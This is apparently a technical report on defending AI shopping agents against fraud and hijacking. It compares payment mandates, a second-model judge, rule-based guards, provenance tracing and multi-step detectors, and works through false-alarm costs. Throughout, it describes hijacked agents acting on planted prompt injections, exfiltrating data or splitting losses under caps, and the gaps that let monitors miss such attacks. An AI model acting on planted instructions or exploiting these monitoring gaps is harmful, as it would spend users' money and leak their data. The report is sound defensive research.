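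The current AP2 specification deals with part of this. Its hash ties a payment to one merchant's order, which should block redirection once the agent has closed the mandate. The specification also forbids an agent from presenting another open mandate until the agent receives notice that a merchant or payment company rejected the previous one. But a hijacked agent might ignore that rule, so the companies receiving mandates would still need their own record of the ones they have accepted. Read literally, the rule would also make Ana approve a new mandate for every household order, unless developers add a type of limit for repeat purchases.

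Neither test helps if an attacker gets the agent to use a fresh, valid mandate for the wrong purchase. The eBay paper leaves that problem to checks on the user's intent.

### A second model as judge

*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes the User Alignment Critic, a separate model built with Google's Gemini that checks each action Chrome's AI agent plans against the user's stated goal. The browser's main model reads web pages and plans the actions. Before the browser carries one out, the critic receives a description of it and vetoes it if it doesn't serve the goal. After a veto, the critic sends feedback to the main model, which can try another plan or, after repeated failures, hand control back to the user.

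The critic receives only metadata about the action, not the page's unfiltered content. This protects it from direct injection, such as an instruction in a product review that misleads the main model. Some indirect routes may remain, because the metadata could include text the seller wrote, such as a product title.

The critic also vets actions other than payments, so it would at least have reviewed the step that leaked the user's data in Kankaala's coat-buying test, which a check on transactions would not have covered.

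Without page content, the critic lacks most of the evidence that a deal is bad. An agent asked for slippers might choose a listing at a quarter of the normal price with suspiciously perfect reviews, but the proposed action, buying slippers, would still match the goal. Case C, the overpriced household goods, would probably pass for the same reason. Parker acknowledges that the critic has less context but argues that its job is simpler, since it only has to approve or reject.

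Google still described the critic as limited to metadata in August 2026 (Berschadski, 2026, *Future Mode Part 2*). Neither post gives error rates, so it is unclear how many bad actions the critic stops or how many good ones it vetoes. Chrome also requires the user's approval before any financial transaction, so it doesn't rely on the critic alone for payments.

### Rules and judges compared

Ghosh (2026), in *Proof-Gated Signing*, tested fixed rules and a language-model judge on the same transactions. The setting was cryptocurrency wallets controlled by AI agents, where a completed payment is hard to reverse. Ghosh's own guard first runs the proposed transaction on a copy of the blockchain to find out what the wallet would gain and lose. A solver, which is a program that can prove statements about numbers, then tests two limits for every price within 0.5% of the quoted one:

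$$L \le 0.03\,V + 25 \qquad \text{and} \qquad L_{\text{earlier}} + L \le 5000$$

V is the dollar value leaving the wallet, excluding payments to approved recipients, and L is the part of V not offset by value coming back. An exchange of $10,000 of one currency for another may therefore lose up to $325. The second limit caps the total loss in a session at $5,000. Other rules restrict who can receive money and who can control the wallet.

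The guard then attaches conditions to the transaction, such as the minimum amount the wallet must receive. If the outcome violates any condition, the wallet cancels the whole transaction. The conditions are needed because an attacker can change a fee or a price after the guard checks the transaction.

Ghosh wrote 260 scenarios, 140 harmful and 120 harmless. The full guard prevented harm in 131 of the harmful ones and allowed 117 of the harmless ones. An allowlist, which is a fixed list of approved recipients and actions, managed 100 and 100. The judge, Claude Opus 5.5, received the user's task and a readable version of the transaction, but Ghosh tested it on only 120 of the scenarios. Adding up the results for each type of scenario in that smaller set gives a direct comparison:

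| Defence | Attacks stopped, of 60 | Harmless transactions allowed, of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Allowlist | 50 | 50 |
| Judge | 35 | 51 |
| Judge shown the simulated outcome | 35 | 59 |
| Simulation and rules, no attached conditions | 41 | 58 |
| Full guard | 56 | 58 |

The judge was worse than the list at exact comparisons. It approved four of ten payments to the wrong recipient, while the list blocked all ten. But the list also blocked all five trades on an honest exchange that wasn't on it, and the judge approved all five. Ana's suitcase from a new seller is a similar case. Because the judge didn't automatically reject unfamiliar services, it also approved four of five trades on a fake exchange and all five deposits with a fake transfer service. Ghosh points out that such transactions look identical to legitimate ones until the money disappears.

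When the judge was shown the simulated outcome, it caught the fake exchange every time and allowed more harmless transactions. But the simulation made it worse at catching another attack, in which the owner of an exchange replaced its software after the check. The judge approved two of those five trades without the simulation and all five with it, because the simulated trade had gone well. Information about a purchase is useful to a judge only if it is still true at the time of payment. In ordinary shopping, AP2's hash partly protects against later changes, since a changed order no longer matches the mandate.

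All nine of the full guard's failures in the larger test came from one kind of attack, which made 20 to 30 trades that each lost about 1.8%. Every trade was within the 3% limit, so only the session cap limited the total. Ana's instruction has a similar gap, because ten orders of €79 would each pass her €80 limit. She also needs a weekly or monthly limit. A cap also blocks some wanted transactions. In a separate run, Ghosh's cap refused nine of 200 harmless transactions.

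Ghosh designed both the attacks and the guard, used one family of models, and ran the judge on only five examples of each scenario type, so the percentages are weak evidence about shopping. The difference in the types of error is more likely to appear in shopping too, because it comes from how the methods work. A fixed rule compares exact values, so it can't assess a seller it doesn't list. A judge can assess an unfamiliar seller but may accept a good imitation.

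### Remembering preferences

Memory systems are designed to infer a user's preferences from earlier conversations. In *HabitusMem*, Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model to read a user's history and current request and write short records for the agent. Each record has a claim, the evidence for it, its scope and its status. Ana's remark might become "dislikes hard-shell cases", with her message as the evidence, all trips as the scope and "active" as the status. The status would change to "superseded" if she changed her mind, or to "retracted" if she asked the agent to stop using the remark.

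These fields let a check handle each kind of change differently. A correction means the old record was wrong. A new preference means the record used to be right but no longer applies. A request to forget restricts the use of a record that may still be true.

In one example, a user asked for dog food without naming a brand, a flavour or an address. The records contained all three, along with the bag size. Chicken was out of stock, so the agent bought the beef that the user had already put in her cart. The purchase succeeded in all four attempts.

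Overall accuracy was much lower. Agents with these records correctly answered 53.7% or 48.4% of 5,000 multiple-choice questions about users' preferences, depending on the model. They did better with these records than with five other compact memory systems, but worse than with the whole history. The agents succeeded in all four attempts on about 13% of 771 tasks involving deliveries, local services and travel. When given a correct profile of the user, they did so on 12% of tasks with one model and 16% with the other, so poor memory explains only part of the failure.

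A smaller test checked both whether memory recorded the withdrawal of a preference and whether two agents respected that withdrawal. For each of ten topics, a user stated a preference and later withdrew it. The memory recorded all ten withdrawals, but one agent respected only one of them in its answers and the other only two. Lu and colleagues found a similar problem with preferences that applied only in some situations. When the user was alone and a preference applied only with a partner present, one agent answered correctly ten times out of ten and the other only twice.

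A consistency check could enforce these fields in code instead of relying on the agent to read them. For example, it could flag a purchase supported only by a retracted record. Keeping retracted records is less simple than deleting them, but it lets the check recognise a withdrawn preference if the agent acts on it again. A language model still generates the records, and an attacker may be able to plant false text in the history the model reads.

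Yu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Shopping Companion*, measured how often shopping agents recover preferences that users never recorded as rules. They took about 1.3 million real products from the online marketplace Lazada, then invented remarks about what a user wanted and hid them in chat histories averaging about 106,000 tokens (pieces of words). They tested the agents on 200 tasks, half for a single product and half for a bundle with a voucher and a budget.

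GPT-5, a model from 2025, recovered 74% of the preferences and completed 64.5% of the tasks, with 75% completed for single products and 54% for bundles. Before shopping, the agent listed the preferences it had found, and its success rate rose when a simulated user corrected that list.

| What GPT-5 received | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No separate step for listing preferences | 52.5% |
| A separate step, no correction | 64.5% |
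| A warning that the list had errors or gaps | 68.5% |
| The names of the wrong or missing preferences, but not their values | 70.0% |
| The conversations that contained the preferences | 79.0% |

Even when given the right conversations, GPT-5 failed about a fifth of the tasks. Yu and colleagues examined 69 failures and found that the two most common kinds were choosing products without verifying their features and choosing bundles that didn't meet the requirement to buy from one shop. Comparing the final product with the stated requirements might catch many of these mistakes without improving the agent's memory.

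Newer models may recover more preferences, and language models graded these tasks, so the percentages are approximate. Still, a check that refused every purchase that conflicted with a remembered preference would often be relying on a wrong or outdated one. Remembered preferences are better used to choose between products or to prompt a question to the user.

### When the sources conflict

If Ana's request, instruction and habits disagree, the check needs an order of priority. One reasonable set of rules is:

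1. Only statements that come directly from the user can give permission. A web page can't, and neither can the agent's own account of what the user said.
2. A current request overrides a standing instruction on the points it mentions, for that purchase only. Other conditions still apply.
3. A standing instruction overrides remembered preferences and past behaviour.
4. Remembered preferences can narrow the agent's choice or prompt a question, but they can't expand what it may buy.
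5. If a statement has two reasonable readings that lead to different decisions, the check asks.

Under these rules, the check can refuse the purchase in Case A without calculating a deviation score, because Ana never requested gift cards and her standing instruction doesn't permit them.

In Case B, yesterday's request permits a suitcase and sets its own limit of €350, so neither the €80 limit nor the restriction to household goods applies. The request doesn't mention sellers. Ana may have meant her rule about new sellers to cover everything the agent buys, or only the household orders. Under the fifth rule, the check asks her whether she accepts this seller, but it doesn't need to ask about the price, the goods or the hour. Her answer could also settle which she meant, so that the check doesn't have to ask again.

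Case C still passes every rule.

The second and third rules together let a recent request override history, because the request is more direct evidence of what Ana wants today than her past purchases, which may be months out of date. People also tend to make explicit requests for things they don't usually buy, so a check that gave priority to habits would obstruct many of the purchases users had most clearly asked for.

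The main objection is that the request may not be Ana's. Its value as evidence depends on how easily an attacker could produce it. If R is a record of a matching request, finding R multiplies the odds of an attack by

$$\frac{P(R \mid \text{attack})}{P(R \mid \text{wanted purchase})}$$

Suppose 90% of wanted purchases as unusual as the suitcase come with a matching request. If the check keeps its own copy of what Ana typed, a hijacked agent can't easily invent a request, and perhaps one attack in 1,000 matches a real one by chance. Finding a matching request then divides the odds of an attack by 900. But someone who has taken over Ana's account can type a request to match any purchase. In that case, finding a match multiplies the odds of an attack by 1/0.9, or about 1.1, so it provides no reassurance, and her past behaviour is the main evidence left.

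AP2 makes requests harder to forge by having users authenticate themselves, for example with a fingerprint, before the agent buys in their absence. This doesn't help if a scammer has deceived the user, because the user then authenticates the request willingly.

Vague wording is another reason for caution, because the models in Manic's simulated shopping trips fell for fake deals more often when the user asked for the best value. A request for good value shouldn't count as approval of an unknown seller or an implausible price.

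The case for letting a request override purchase history is therefore strongest when the request is specific, the login is secure and the user could undo the purchase. Ana can usually return a suitcase, so her request should be enough to approve everything about the purchase except the seller. A thief can spend gift cards within minutes, so a 3 a.m. request from her account for €340 of them would be worth confirming with her on another device, even though the purchase would match the request exactly.

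## What changes when software makes the purchase

Fraud systems learned what is normal from people who did their own shopping. When an agent shops for a user, some of the signals that linked a purchase to the user disappear, and others must be interpreted differently. For example, the time the user types a request still reflects their habits, but the time the agent pays may not.

### Signals that weaken

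Banks and shops can recognise customers partly by how they type, scroll and move the mouse. FICO's *How Fraud Defences Must Evolve to Protect Agentic Commerce* points out that an agent buying through a direct software connection does none of these things. FICO, which sells fraud-detection software, adds that nobody yet has a baseline for normal agent behaviour.

Other agents use an ordinary browser, but they don't type like their users. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) recorded seven browsing agents and 56 students as they booked flights, shopped and posted in a forum on a test website. The students typed far more slowly and irregularly than any agent. Three agents pasted their text, Claude filled in fields without keystrokes unless told to type, and the other three averaged 1 to 10 milliseconds between keystrokes. A classifier that used typing, scrolling and mouse movements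 almost never confused an agent with a person or with another agent. *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026) also reports detecting every agent, although its human data came from people solving CAPTCHAs, not shopping.

These patterns can show which product is making the purchase, but not whose agent it is. If Ana and a thief use the same product, their agents will probably type the same way.

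Whether a shop can still recognise Ana's device depends on where the agent runs. ChatGPT Agent and Manus run on remote servers, so the shop sees details of those servers instead of Ana's laptop. In Wang and colleagues' tests, most agents running on the user's own computer reported its real properties, which a check could still recognise. But if a planted instruction hijacks such an agent, the agent's purchases still come from a device the shop may recognise.

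A burst of purchases used to be suspicious because a person can't make hundreds of them in a few seconds. FICO argues that an authorised agent can, so speed no longer indicates fraud. Agents aren't always fast, though. In *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026), the median agent visit to a shop lasted 44 seconds from first to last request, compared with 39 for people and 4 for simple bots. Still, if Ana asks her agent to furnish a spare room, it might place five orders within a minute.

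Regular timing is also weaker evidence of fraud than it was. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, note that an agent paying a data service $0.001 per query will legitimately make many identical payments. Srivastava and Paul (2026), in *Agentic Commerce Bench*, simulated fraud against paying agents. Their detectors flagged 11% of attacks involving rapid payments and 6.5% of honest sessions, but the test included only 37 such attacks, so the difference could be chance. A cap on total spending still limits the loss, even if the speed of the payments doesn't show who is behind them.

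### Why 3 a.m. should lose its weight

The suitcase purchase in Case B had a surprise of 4.6 for its hour because Ana made only 1% of her past purchases between midnight and 5 a.m. She made those purchases herself, but her agent can pay at any hour, perhaps when it finishes comparing suitcases or when a price drops. If the agent's purchases are spread evenly across the day, 5/24 of them, or 21%, will fall in those five hours. The surprise for the hour is then only 1.6, and the total for Case B drops from 13.2 to 10.2.

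Even 1.6 is too high, because the hour matters only if attacks are more or less likely than wanted purchases to happen then. Suppose thieves make 10% of their purchases with stolen cards between midnight and 5 a.m. Compared with Ana's own 1%, that multiplies the odds of fraud by 10. A planted instruction, however, takes effect whenever the agent happens to read it, so a hijacked agent's purchases should follow the same hours as its normal ones:

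$$\frac{P(\text{night} \mid \text{attack})}{P(\text{night} \mid \text{wanted purchase})} = \frac{0.21}{0.21} = 1$$

The check should therefore leave the hour out. That reduces the score to 8.6, all of it from the amount and the new seller. The score for the gift cards in Case A also falls by 4.6, so the two scores stay equal. An attacker who can choose the hour might prefer the night, when Ana is asleep and slow to react. If there were evidence of this, the check should give the hour some weight again.

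The check should compare Ana's habits with the time of her request, not the time of the payment. She types her requests herself, so one at 3 a.m. would still be unusual and might mean that someone has taken over her account.

### Signals that remain

The other features of a purchase are still useful, though some need adjusting.

| Signal | Why it still helps | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Seller | Some sellers are riskier than others, whoever is shopping | An agent that compares many shops will use new sellers more often, so newness deserves less weight |
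| Goods | Thieves prefer goods they can resell quickly, such as gift cards | Little |
| Amount | Ana's budget is the same whoever shops | The agent may split one large purchase into several orders |
| Delivery address | A thief usually needs the goods sent somewhere else | The address doesn't help with codes sent by email |
| Link to a request | A wanted purchase should trace back to something Ana asked for | This is mostly new, because people shopping for themselves leave no such record |

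The delivery address helps distinguish Case A from Case B. A suitcase sent to Ana's home is of little use to an outside thief, although a dishonest seller could still profit from the sale. Gift-card codes, by contrast, can go to any email address.

Linking each payment to a request can also expose double payments caused by retries. If each request has its own number, the check can tell a second payment for one order from a second order for the same item. In Srivastava and Paul's simulation, a test for duplicate charges flagged 410 of the 411 sessions in which an agent accidentally paid twice.

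### A separate profile for the agent

If the check adds the agent's purchases to Ana's own profile, the profile becomes less useful. Suppose the agent makes 100 purchases over the next year, spread evenly across the day, so that about 21 happen at night. Adding them to Ana's 200 raises her share of night purchases from 1% to 7.7%. The surprise of a night purchase then falls from 4.6 to 2.6, even if a thief makes it with her card number and no agent is involved. With separate profiles, the surprise would stay at 4.6 for night purchases that Ana appears to make herself.

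Separate profiles work only if the check can identify who is buying. A mandate that names the agent's cryptographic key can establish this, but undeclared agents are easy to miss. When Wang and colleagues tested seven agents, Cloudflare's bot detection caught only one.

An agent profile can also cover things that the user's profile cannot, such as which sites the agent visits, which tools it uses and in what order, and how often it retries a payment. A hijacked agent may propose an ordinary purchase after an unusual series of steps.

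The simulation by Srivastava and Paul gives some support for keeping a history for each agent. The same five-cent payment might be routine for one agent and over the limit for another, so the detectors compared each payment with that agent's earlier spending. They caught 90% of attacks that exceeded the agent's limit and 89% of those that increased payments gradually, though each figure comes from fewer than 30 attacks. Grouping the payments by agent was also easy, because the company's real payment records always included an agent's identity but included a session number in fewer than 1% of cases.

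### A test that combines both profiles

Kayode Ogunsusi, a credit and fraud risk manager at American Express, tested the Autonomous Commerce Agent Guard System (ACAGS) in *Securing Agentic Commerce Through Behavior-Aware Fraud Detection and Cybersecurity*. The system uses the customer's history, information about the agent and the limits on the agent's authority.

Ogunsusi started with a public set of 1,296,675 synthetic card transactions, 7,506 of them fraudulent. He attached 1,422 simulated agents to the customers' transactions and gave each agent an identity, a level of trust, a spending limit and a permitted scope. He then simulated 12,317 attacks of five kinds. A classifier built from many small decision trees estimated the probability of fraud, and fixed rules tested whether the agent had stayed within its authority.

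He measured the classifier with the F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

A perfect classifier scores 1. Averaged over ten runs, the score was 0.52 with basic transaction features. Adding comparisons with the customer's past behaviour raised it to 0.67, and then adding the agent features raised it only to 0.69.

ACAGS did much worse on one kind of attack than on the other four:

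| Simulated attack | Detected | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acts outside its permitted scope | 100% | All rejected |
| Someone misuses delegated authority | 100% | All rejected |
| Agent departs sharply from its usual pattern | 99.77% | 97.79% sent for review |
| Someone impersonates a trusted agent | 99.73% | 83.46% sent for review, 16.15% rejected |
| Attacker takes over a legitimate agent | 72.27% | 72.52% sent for review, 27.29% approved |

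The 100% result for scope violations follows from how the test works. The simulation defines the attack as a purchase outside the permitted scope, and ACAGS rejects every such purchase. The result shows that the rule runs correctly, but not that the system can recognise an attack nobody wrote a rule for. Much the same is true of misused authority, because another rule rejects invalid delegations.

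A compromised agent has valid credentials and may stay within its permissions, so this test is the closest to the case of a hijacked shopping agent. ACAGS approved more than a quarter of these transactions.

ACAGS also rejected or sent for review 1.03% of transactions labelled legitimate, but this may not be its false-alarm rate, because some of those transactions may have been attacks. The data contain 12,317 attacks and only 7,506 transactions labelled as fraud. If Ogunsusi placed the attacks on existing transactions and kept the original labels, at least 4,811 attacks are on transactions labelled legitimate.

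The published figures suggest that he did. The final test covered 259,335 transactions, exactly a fifth of the original number, so the simulation doesn't seem to have added any. The overall rate of review and rejection is consistent with the separate rates for fraudulent and legitimate transactions only if about 1,500 of the test transactions were labelled as fraud. That is a fifth of the original 7,506, so the attacks don't seem to have changed the labels either.

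In that case, some of the "legitimate" transactions that ACAGS stopped were actually attacks. The 1.03% amounts to about 2,660 transactions, and a fifth of the simulated attacks is about 2,460, so attacks could account for most of the 2,660. The actual false-alarm rate would then be well below 1.03%, and precision calculated from these labels would be too low. The paper doesn't explain how the attacked transactions were labelled, so the actual rate is unknown.

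Other results are also hard to reconcile. The same type of classifier scored 0.79 in an earlier comparison, higher than in any of the three later tests, and the paper does not explain why. The counts published for that comparison add up to 261,186 transactions, but a fifth of the data is 259,335.

The simulation also can't show whether the hour of a purchase helps detect fraud when agents shop. Ogunsusi attached agents to purchases that a program had generated to resemble human shopping, so the agents shopped at human hours. This is partly why night-time activity remained a sign of fraud in his model.

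### Tracing where a purchase came from

Another approach is to examine the steps that led to a purchase. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026) describes a system that records each tool an agent uses and the source of every value the agent passes to it. A seller's account number, for example, might come from the user's request, a trusted contact list or a web page that an outsider could have altered.

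Agent-Sentry learns from earlier runs, some normal and some hijacked, and checks each new action in up to three stages:

1. A classifier compares 17 features of the action with those runs. The features include the earlier steps, the share of values that came from outside text, and the number of sensitive values missing from the user's request. The classifier allows the action if it puts the probability of an attack below 0.33, blocks it at 0.66 or above, and passes anything in between to the next stage.
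2. A lookup allows the action if its sensitive values, such as recipients and product numbers, appeared in earlier normal runs and now come from a trusted source.
3. A language model compares any remaining action with the user's request and decides whether to allow it.

In one example from the paper, some users want to email an address that attackers also use. A fixed list of approved addresses must either include it and let the attack through, or exclude it and block emails that users want to send. Agent-Sentry can distinguish the attack from a legitimate email because, in the attack, the address came from outside text and the user never asked for an email.

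Shopping makes this comparison harder because a legitimate shopping agent finds most of its products on web pages. The seller's details came from a web page in both Case A and Case B, so Agent-Sentry would probably need the language model to tell the two cases apart.

This difficulty shows in Agent-Sentry's higher error rates for the shopping agent. Across seven kinds of agent, Agent-Sentry wrongly blocked 3.6% of normal runs and missed 3.2% of attacks. For the shopping agent, it wrongly blocked 6.3% of normal runs (about 20 of 319) and missed 9.7% of attacks (about 17 of 175). The language model had to decide 15% of the shopping agent's actions, compared with 3.1% overall.

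Used alone with carefully tuned instructions, the language model did about as well as the full system, wrongly blocking 2.0% of normal runs and missing 4.6% of attacks. With untuned instructions, it wrongly blocked 18% of normal runs and missed 24.5% of attacks, which supports using it only when the other stages can't decide. It also takes about 1.2 seconds per decision, while the first two stages take a few milliseconds.

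The paper's abstract reports a different result, with 94.3% of attacks blocked and 95.1% of normal runs allowed on two existing sets of tasks. Sequeira and Iqbal got these figures from a version that replaced the classifier with mined rules, and they fitted those rules to the same runs they used for testing. When they tested on separate runs, the rules blocked 93.2% of attacks and allowed 87.1% of normal runs.

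Agent-Sentry has other weaknesses. It relies on the agent's own model to identify where each value came from, although it checks some of those answers against the original text. It also can't reliably detect a false value in content that otherwise looks normal, such as a convincing invoice with the attacker's account number. The overpriced household goods in Case C might pass for the same reason. Agent-Sentry assumes that the user is genuine, so it doesn't protect Ana if someone takes over her account.

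### Looking for attacks spread over several steps

An attack may consist of steps that each look harmless. Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Low-Latency Fraud Detection Layer for Detecting Adversarial Interaction Patterns*, built a detector that scores the whole interaction so far before the agent takes its next action. (They are a different group from the one that tested *Shopping Companion*.)

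The detector uses 42 features in five groups: the current text, the session history, the proposed tool, the surrounding content, and signals adapted from fraud detection. The fraud-detection signals include the share of the last three turns that used a high-risk tool, whether an email recipient is new, and how soon the agent sends something out after reading a sensitive file.

The team generated 12,000 interactions from templates and tested the detector on 2,400 of them, half of which were attacks. It scored each interaction after every turn. Precision was 0.90, recall was 0.66 and F1 was 0.76. The detector still stopped 92% of attacks, because it needs to recognise an attack only once before the harm occurs. A detector that read only the current turn stopped 15%, and one that read the last three turns stopped 77%. The new detector took 4.6 milliseconds, about a ninth as long as either alternative.

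As with the scope violations in ACAGS, the test favours the detector. One of the four simulated attacks is a quick series of high-risk actions, and the team designed a feature to measure that. Another attack reads a sensitive file and then emails it out, and a second feature measures the gap between those steps. The fraud signals alone achieved an F1 of 0.76, but they might do worse against attackers who don't follow the templates.

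The simulated agents could fetch web pages, summarise text, read files, send emails and run commands, but they couldn't make payments. The method may still be useful alongside a consistency check. For example, the data leak in Kankaala's coat-buying test followed a sequence much like that of the file-and-email attack.

### When the agent or its model is replaced

If Ana switches to another company's agent, or the company behind her current agent updates its model, the agent's profile may immediately become outdated, while her own remains valid because her needs and budget haven't changed.

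When Sequeira and Iqbal trained Agent-Sentry on their own tasks and tested it on tasks from elsewhere, the share of normal runs it allowed fell from 96.4% to 64.4%. For the shopping agent, it fell from 93.7% to 45.5%, or 5 of 11 runs. The share of attacks blocked fell much less, from 96.8% to 90.9%. The new tasks had differently worded requests and unfamiliar sequences of tools. A new model could also change the sequence of tools and might again mainly cause false alarms, though this experiment did not test that.

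Typing patterns may not last either. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) reported that ChatGPT and Claude entered text one character at a time, but in tests by Wang and colleagues, ChatGPT Agent pasted its text and Claude usually filled in fields directly. The two studies may have used different products or versions, which is a reason not to treat such patterns as permanent.

After an update, the check can use data from other users of the new version, as it does for users with short histories. Suppose the old version made 100 purchases without using a digital wallet, but the new version uses one for 60% of other users' purchases. If the check keeps the old history and counts the other users' data as 20 purchases, it estimates the probability of a wallet payment as 12/120, or 10%, which gives a surprise of 2.3. If it discards the old history, the estimate is 60% and the surprise is 0.5.

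Comparing users also helps to show why an agent's behaviour changed. If thousands of agents start using digital wallets on the same day, the likely cause is an update, but if only Ana's does, someone may have tampered with it. The comparison could be misleading if an attacker had compromised the provider, because every agent might then change at once.

Another risk of discarding the history is that an attacker could claim to be a new version and start with a clean record. The check should therefore require proof of the change, such as a signed notice from the provider or Ana's approval on a trusted screen. It can't refuse every agent without a history because, as Srivastava and Paul point out, no new customer has one. Ana's spending limits don't depend on the agent's history, so they can apply throughout.

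### Evidence from real agent payments

None of these studies tests a detector on real agent purchases that include confirmed cases of fraud. Two use real payment data, both from x402, a system that lets software pay for online services in digital currency.

Ling and colleagues examined 136.7 million x402 payments, worth $44.1 million, made over 280 days up to June 2026. They found that 21% were fictitious, meaning an account paid itself or the money went round a closed loop. Another 64% stayed within linked groups of accounts. Only 15% went to a recipient outside any group they could identify. The records don't show which payments were thefts, or whether an AI agent or a simple script made them.

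Srivastava and Paul, who work at the payments company Gordon AI, based their simulation on 1,068 real payments by six agents, one of which made 82% of them. They simulated the attacks. The median real payment was $0.007, so these records are weak evidence of how an agent would behave when buying a €340 suitcase.

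## False alarms: how many there are and what they cost

A consistency check examines every purchase, and users want almost all of them. A check that wrongly flags one wanted purchase in a hundred can therefore raise far more false alarms than correct flags. How much these false alarms matter depends on what the system does after flagging a purchase. If it asks the user to confirm, she may lose only a few seconds, but if it refuses the purchase, she may miss out on it entirely.

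### From base rate to precision

Precision depends on the base rate b, the detection rate d (the share of bad purchases, meaning fraudulent or hijacked ones, that the check flags) and the false-alarm rate f (the share of wanted purchases that it flags). Out of all purchases, a share bd is both bad and flagged, and a share (1 − b)f is wanted but flagged anyway. Bayes' rule then gives

$$\text{precision} = \frac{b\,d}{b\,d + (1-b)\,f}$$

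*The Base-rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) uses Bayes' rule to show that false alarms limit the performance of systems that detect computer break-ins. Its example is a medical test that is 99% accurate and a disease that affects one person in 10,000. In a population of a million, 100 people have the disease and 99 of them test positive, but so do 9,999 healthy people. Someone who tests positive therefore has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

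*Securing Agentic Commerce Through Behavior-Aware Fraud Detection and Cybersecurity* reports that ACAGS, the guard system tested on synthetic card data, flagged 65.09% of fraudulent transactions and 1.03% of legitimate ones for review or rejection. Fraud made up 0.58% of the data, so about 27% of the flagged transactions were fraudulent. If only one transaction in 10,000 were fraudulent and the system flagged transactions at the same rates, that share would fall to about 0.6%.

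Official figures suggest that real card fraud is much rarer than in that dataset. The EBA and ECB's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025), from the EU's banking regulator and the euro area's central bank, counts 17.06 million fraudulent payments out of 111.05 billion made in 2024 with cards issued in the European Economic Area (EEA), or 0.015%. The rate for remote payments, which include online shopping, was 0.068%. The number of fraudulent card payments in the euro area was relatively stable in the first half of 2025, according to Cyprus Mail's *Card fraud drives surge in Cyprus payment scams* (2026). Fraud is far more common on some types of card, such as US prepaid cards, where it made up 1.12% of transactions in 2023, according to the Federal Reserve's *Regulation II (Debit Card Interchange Fees and Routing)*.

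The table applies the ACAGS detection and false-alarm rates to each of these base rates.

| Base rate | Precision | False alarms per correct flag |
|---|---|---|
| 1.12% (US prepaid cards) | 42% | 1.4 |
| 0.58% (the ACAGS dataset) | 27% | 2.7 |
| 0.068% (EEA remote card payments) | 4.1% | 23 |
| 0.015% (all EEA card payments) | 0.9% | 105 |
| 0.01% (one in 10,000) | 0.6% | 158 |

These precision figures may be too low for two reasons. First, some of the "legitimate" transactions that ACAGS stopped were probably simulated attacks, so its real false-alarm rate may be below 1.03%. If the rate were 0.2%, precision in the last row would be about 3%. Second, the European figures count only payments that went through, so a check that runs before the bank's own fraud controls would also screen the attempts those controls now block.

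When bad transactions are rare, reducing false alarms raises precision more than catching more fraud does. In the last row, catching every bad transaction would raise ACAGS's precision only from 0.6% to 1.0%, while cutting its false-alarm rate to a tenth of its current level would raise it to 5.9%. Half its flags would be right only if it wrongly flagged no more than about one in 15,000 wanted purchases.

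Each user can get few false alarms even when precision is low. Ana makes 200 card purchases a year, so a false-alarm rate of 1.03% would give her about two a year. If one purchase in 10,000 is bad, she would have a bad one only about once every 50 years. Two unnecessary questions a year might not bother her, but a bank with ten million customers like her would have to handle about 20 million false alarms a year.

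False alarms increase quickly when several detectors can each raise a flag. Srivastava and Paul found that seven detectors, each set to flag 10% of honest sessions, would together flag 47%. They therefore set a single false alarm limit for the combined score. With a limit of 1%, the detectors caught 26% of simulated attacks. They caught 44% with a limit of either 5% or 10%, and 69% with a limit of 20%.

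Nobody has published a measured base rate for hijacked shopping agents, and the card-fraud rates shouldn't stand in for one. Prompt-injection tests measure only how often an attack succeeds once an agent has encountered it, but the base rate also depends on how often agents encounter attacks. The rate could change within hours, because one planted instruction on a popular shopping site might reach thousands of agents. A designer should try the check at several base rates before choosing how sensitive to make it.

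### When to approve, ask or refuse

Precision is an average over all flags. To decide about one purchase, the check needs an estimate of the probability p that this purchase is bad, and the costs of getting it wrong:

- L is the loss if a bad purchase goes through, after any refund;
- a is the cost of asking, mainly the user's time and attention;
- m is the share of bad purchases that the user wrongly confirms when asked;
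- D is the cost of refusing a purchase the user wanted.

The expected costs of the three options are

$$C_{\text{approve}} = pL \qquad C_{\text{ask}} = a + pmL \qquad C_{\text{refuse}} = (1-p)D$$

Asking always costs a, and it still lets through the bad purchases that the user confirms by mistake. Refusing costs nothing if the purchase was bad. Comparing the options in pairs gives two thresholds. Asking beats approving when

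$$p > \frac{a}{(1-m)L}$$

and refusing beats asking when

$$p > \frac{D-a}{mL+D}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that L is €340, a is €0.50, m is 0.2 and D is €20. Asking is then better than approving when the probability exceeds about 0.18%, and refusing is better than asking when it exceeds about 22%. Real values would vary between users and purchases.

| Probability that the purchase is bad | Approve | Ask | Refuse | Cheapest |
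|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | €0.34 | €0.57 | €19.98 | Approve |
| 0.6% | €2.04 | €0.91 | €19.88 | Ask |
| 5% | €17.00 | €3.90 | €19.00 | Ask |
| 30% | €102.00 | €20.90 | €14.00 | Refuse |

Asking the user is the best choice over a wide range of probabilities because a question does much less harm than wrongly approving or refusing a purchase. A check that could only approve or refuse would have to refuse every purchase with more than a 5.6% chance of being unwanted, even though the user would want up to 94% of those just above that threshold.

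The rule also explains why a flag that is almost always wrong can still be useful. At a base rate of one in 10,000, a flag from ACAGS would be right about 0.6% of the time. That probability is high enough to justify asking the user about a €340 purchase, but far too low to justify refusing it. At 0.6%, asking is worthwhile only for purchases above roughly €100. The check should approve a flagged €62 household order without asking, because the expected loss is €0.37 and the question alone costs €0.50.

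In Case B, the chance that the flagged €340 suitcase purchase is an attack might start at 0.6%, but Ana asked for the suitcase. Under the earlier assumptions about secure requests, finding a matching request divides the odds of an attack by 900. The expected loss from approving is then about a quarter of a cent, so the only remaining reason to ask her is her unclear rule about new sellers. In Case A, Ana never asked for gift cards, so she loses almost nothing if the check refuses them. Refusing always costs less than asking when D is smaller than a.

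The thresholds depend heavily on the assumptions. If Ana could return a bad suitcase purchase for €15, L would be €15 and asking would be worthwhile only above 4.2%. If she were asleep and the offer expired before she answered, asking could be nearly as bad as refusing. And if she approved 80% of bad purchases without reading the question, as people may start to do after many questions, asking would be best only between about 0.7% and 6.7%.

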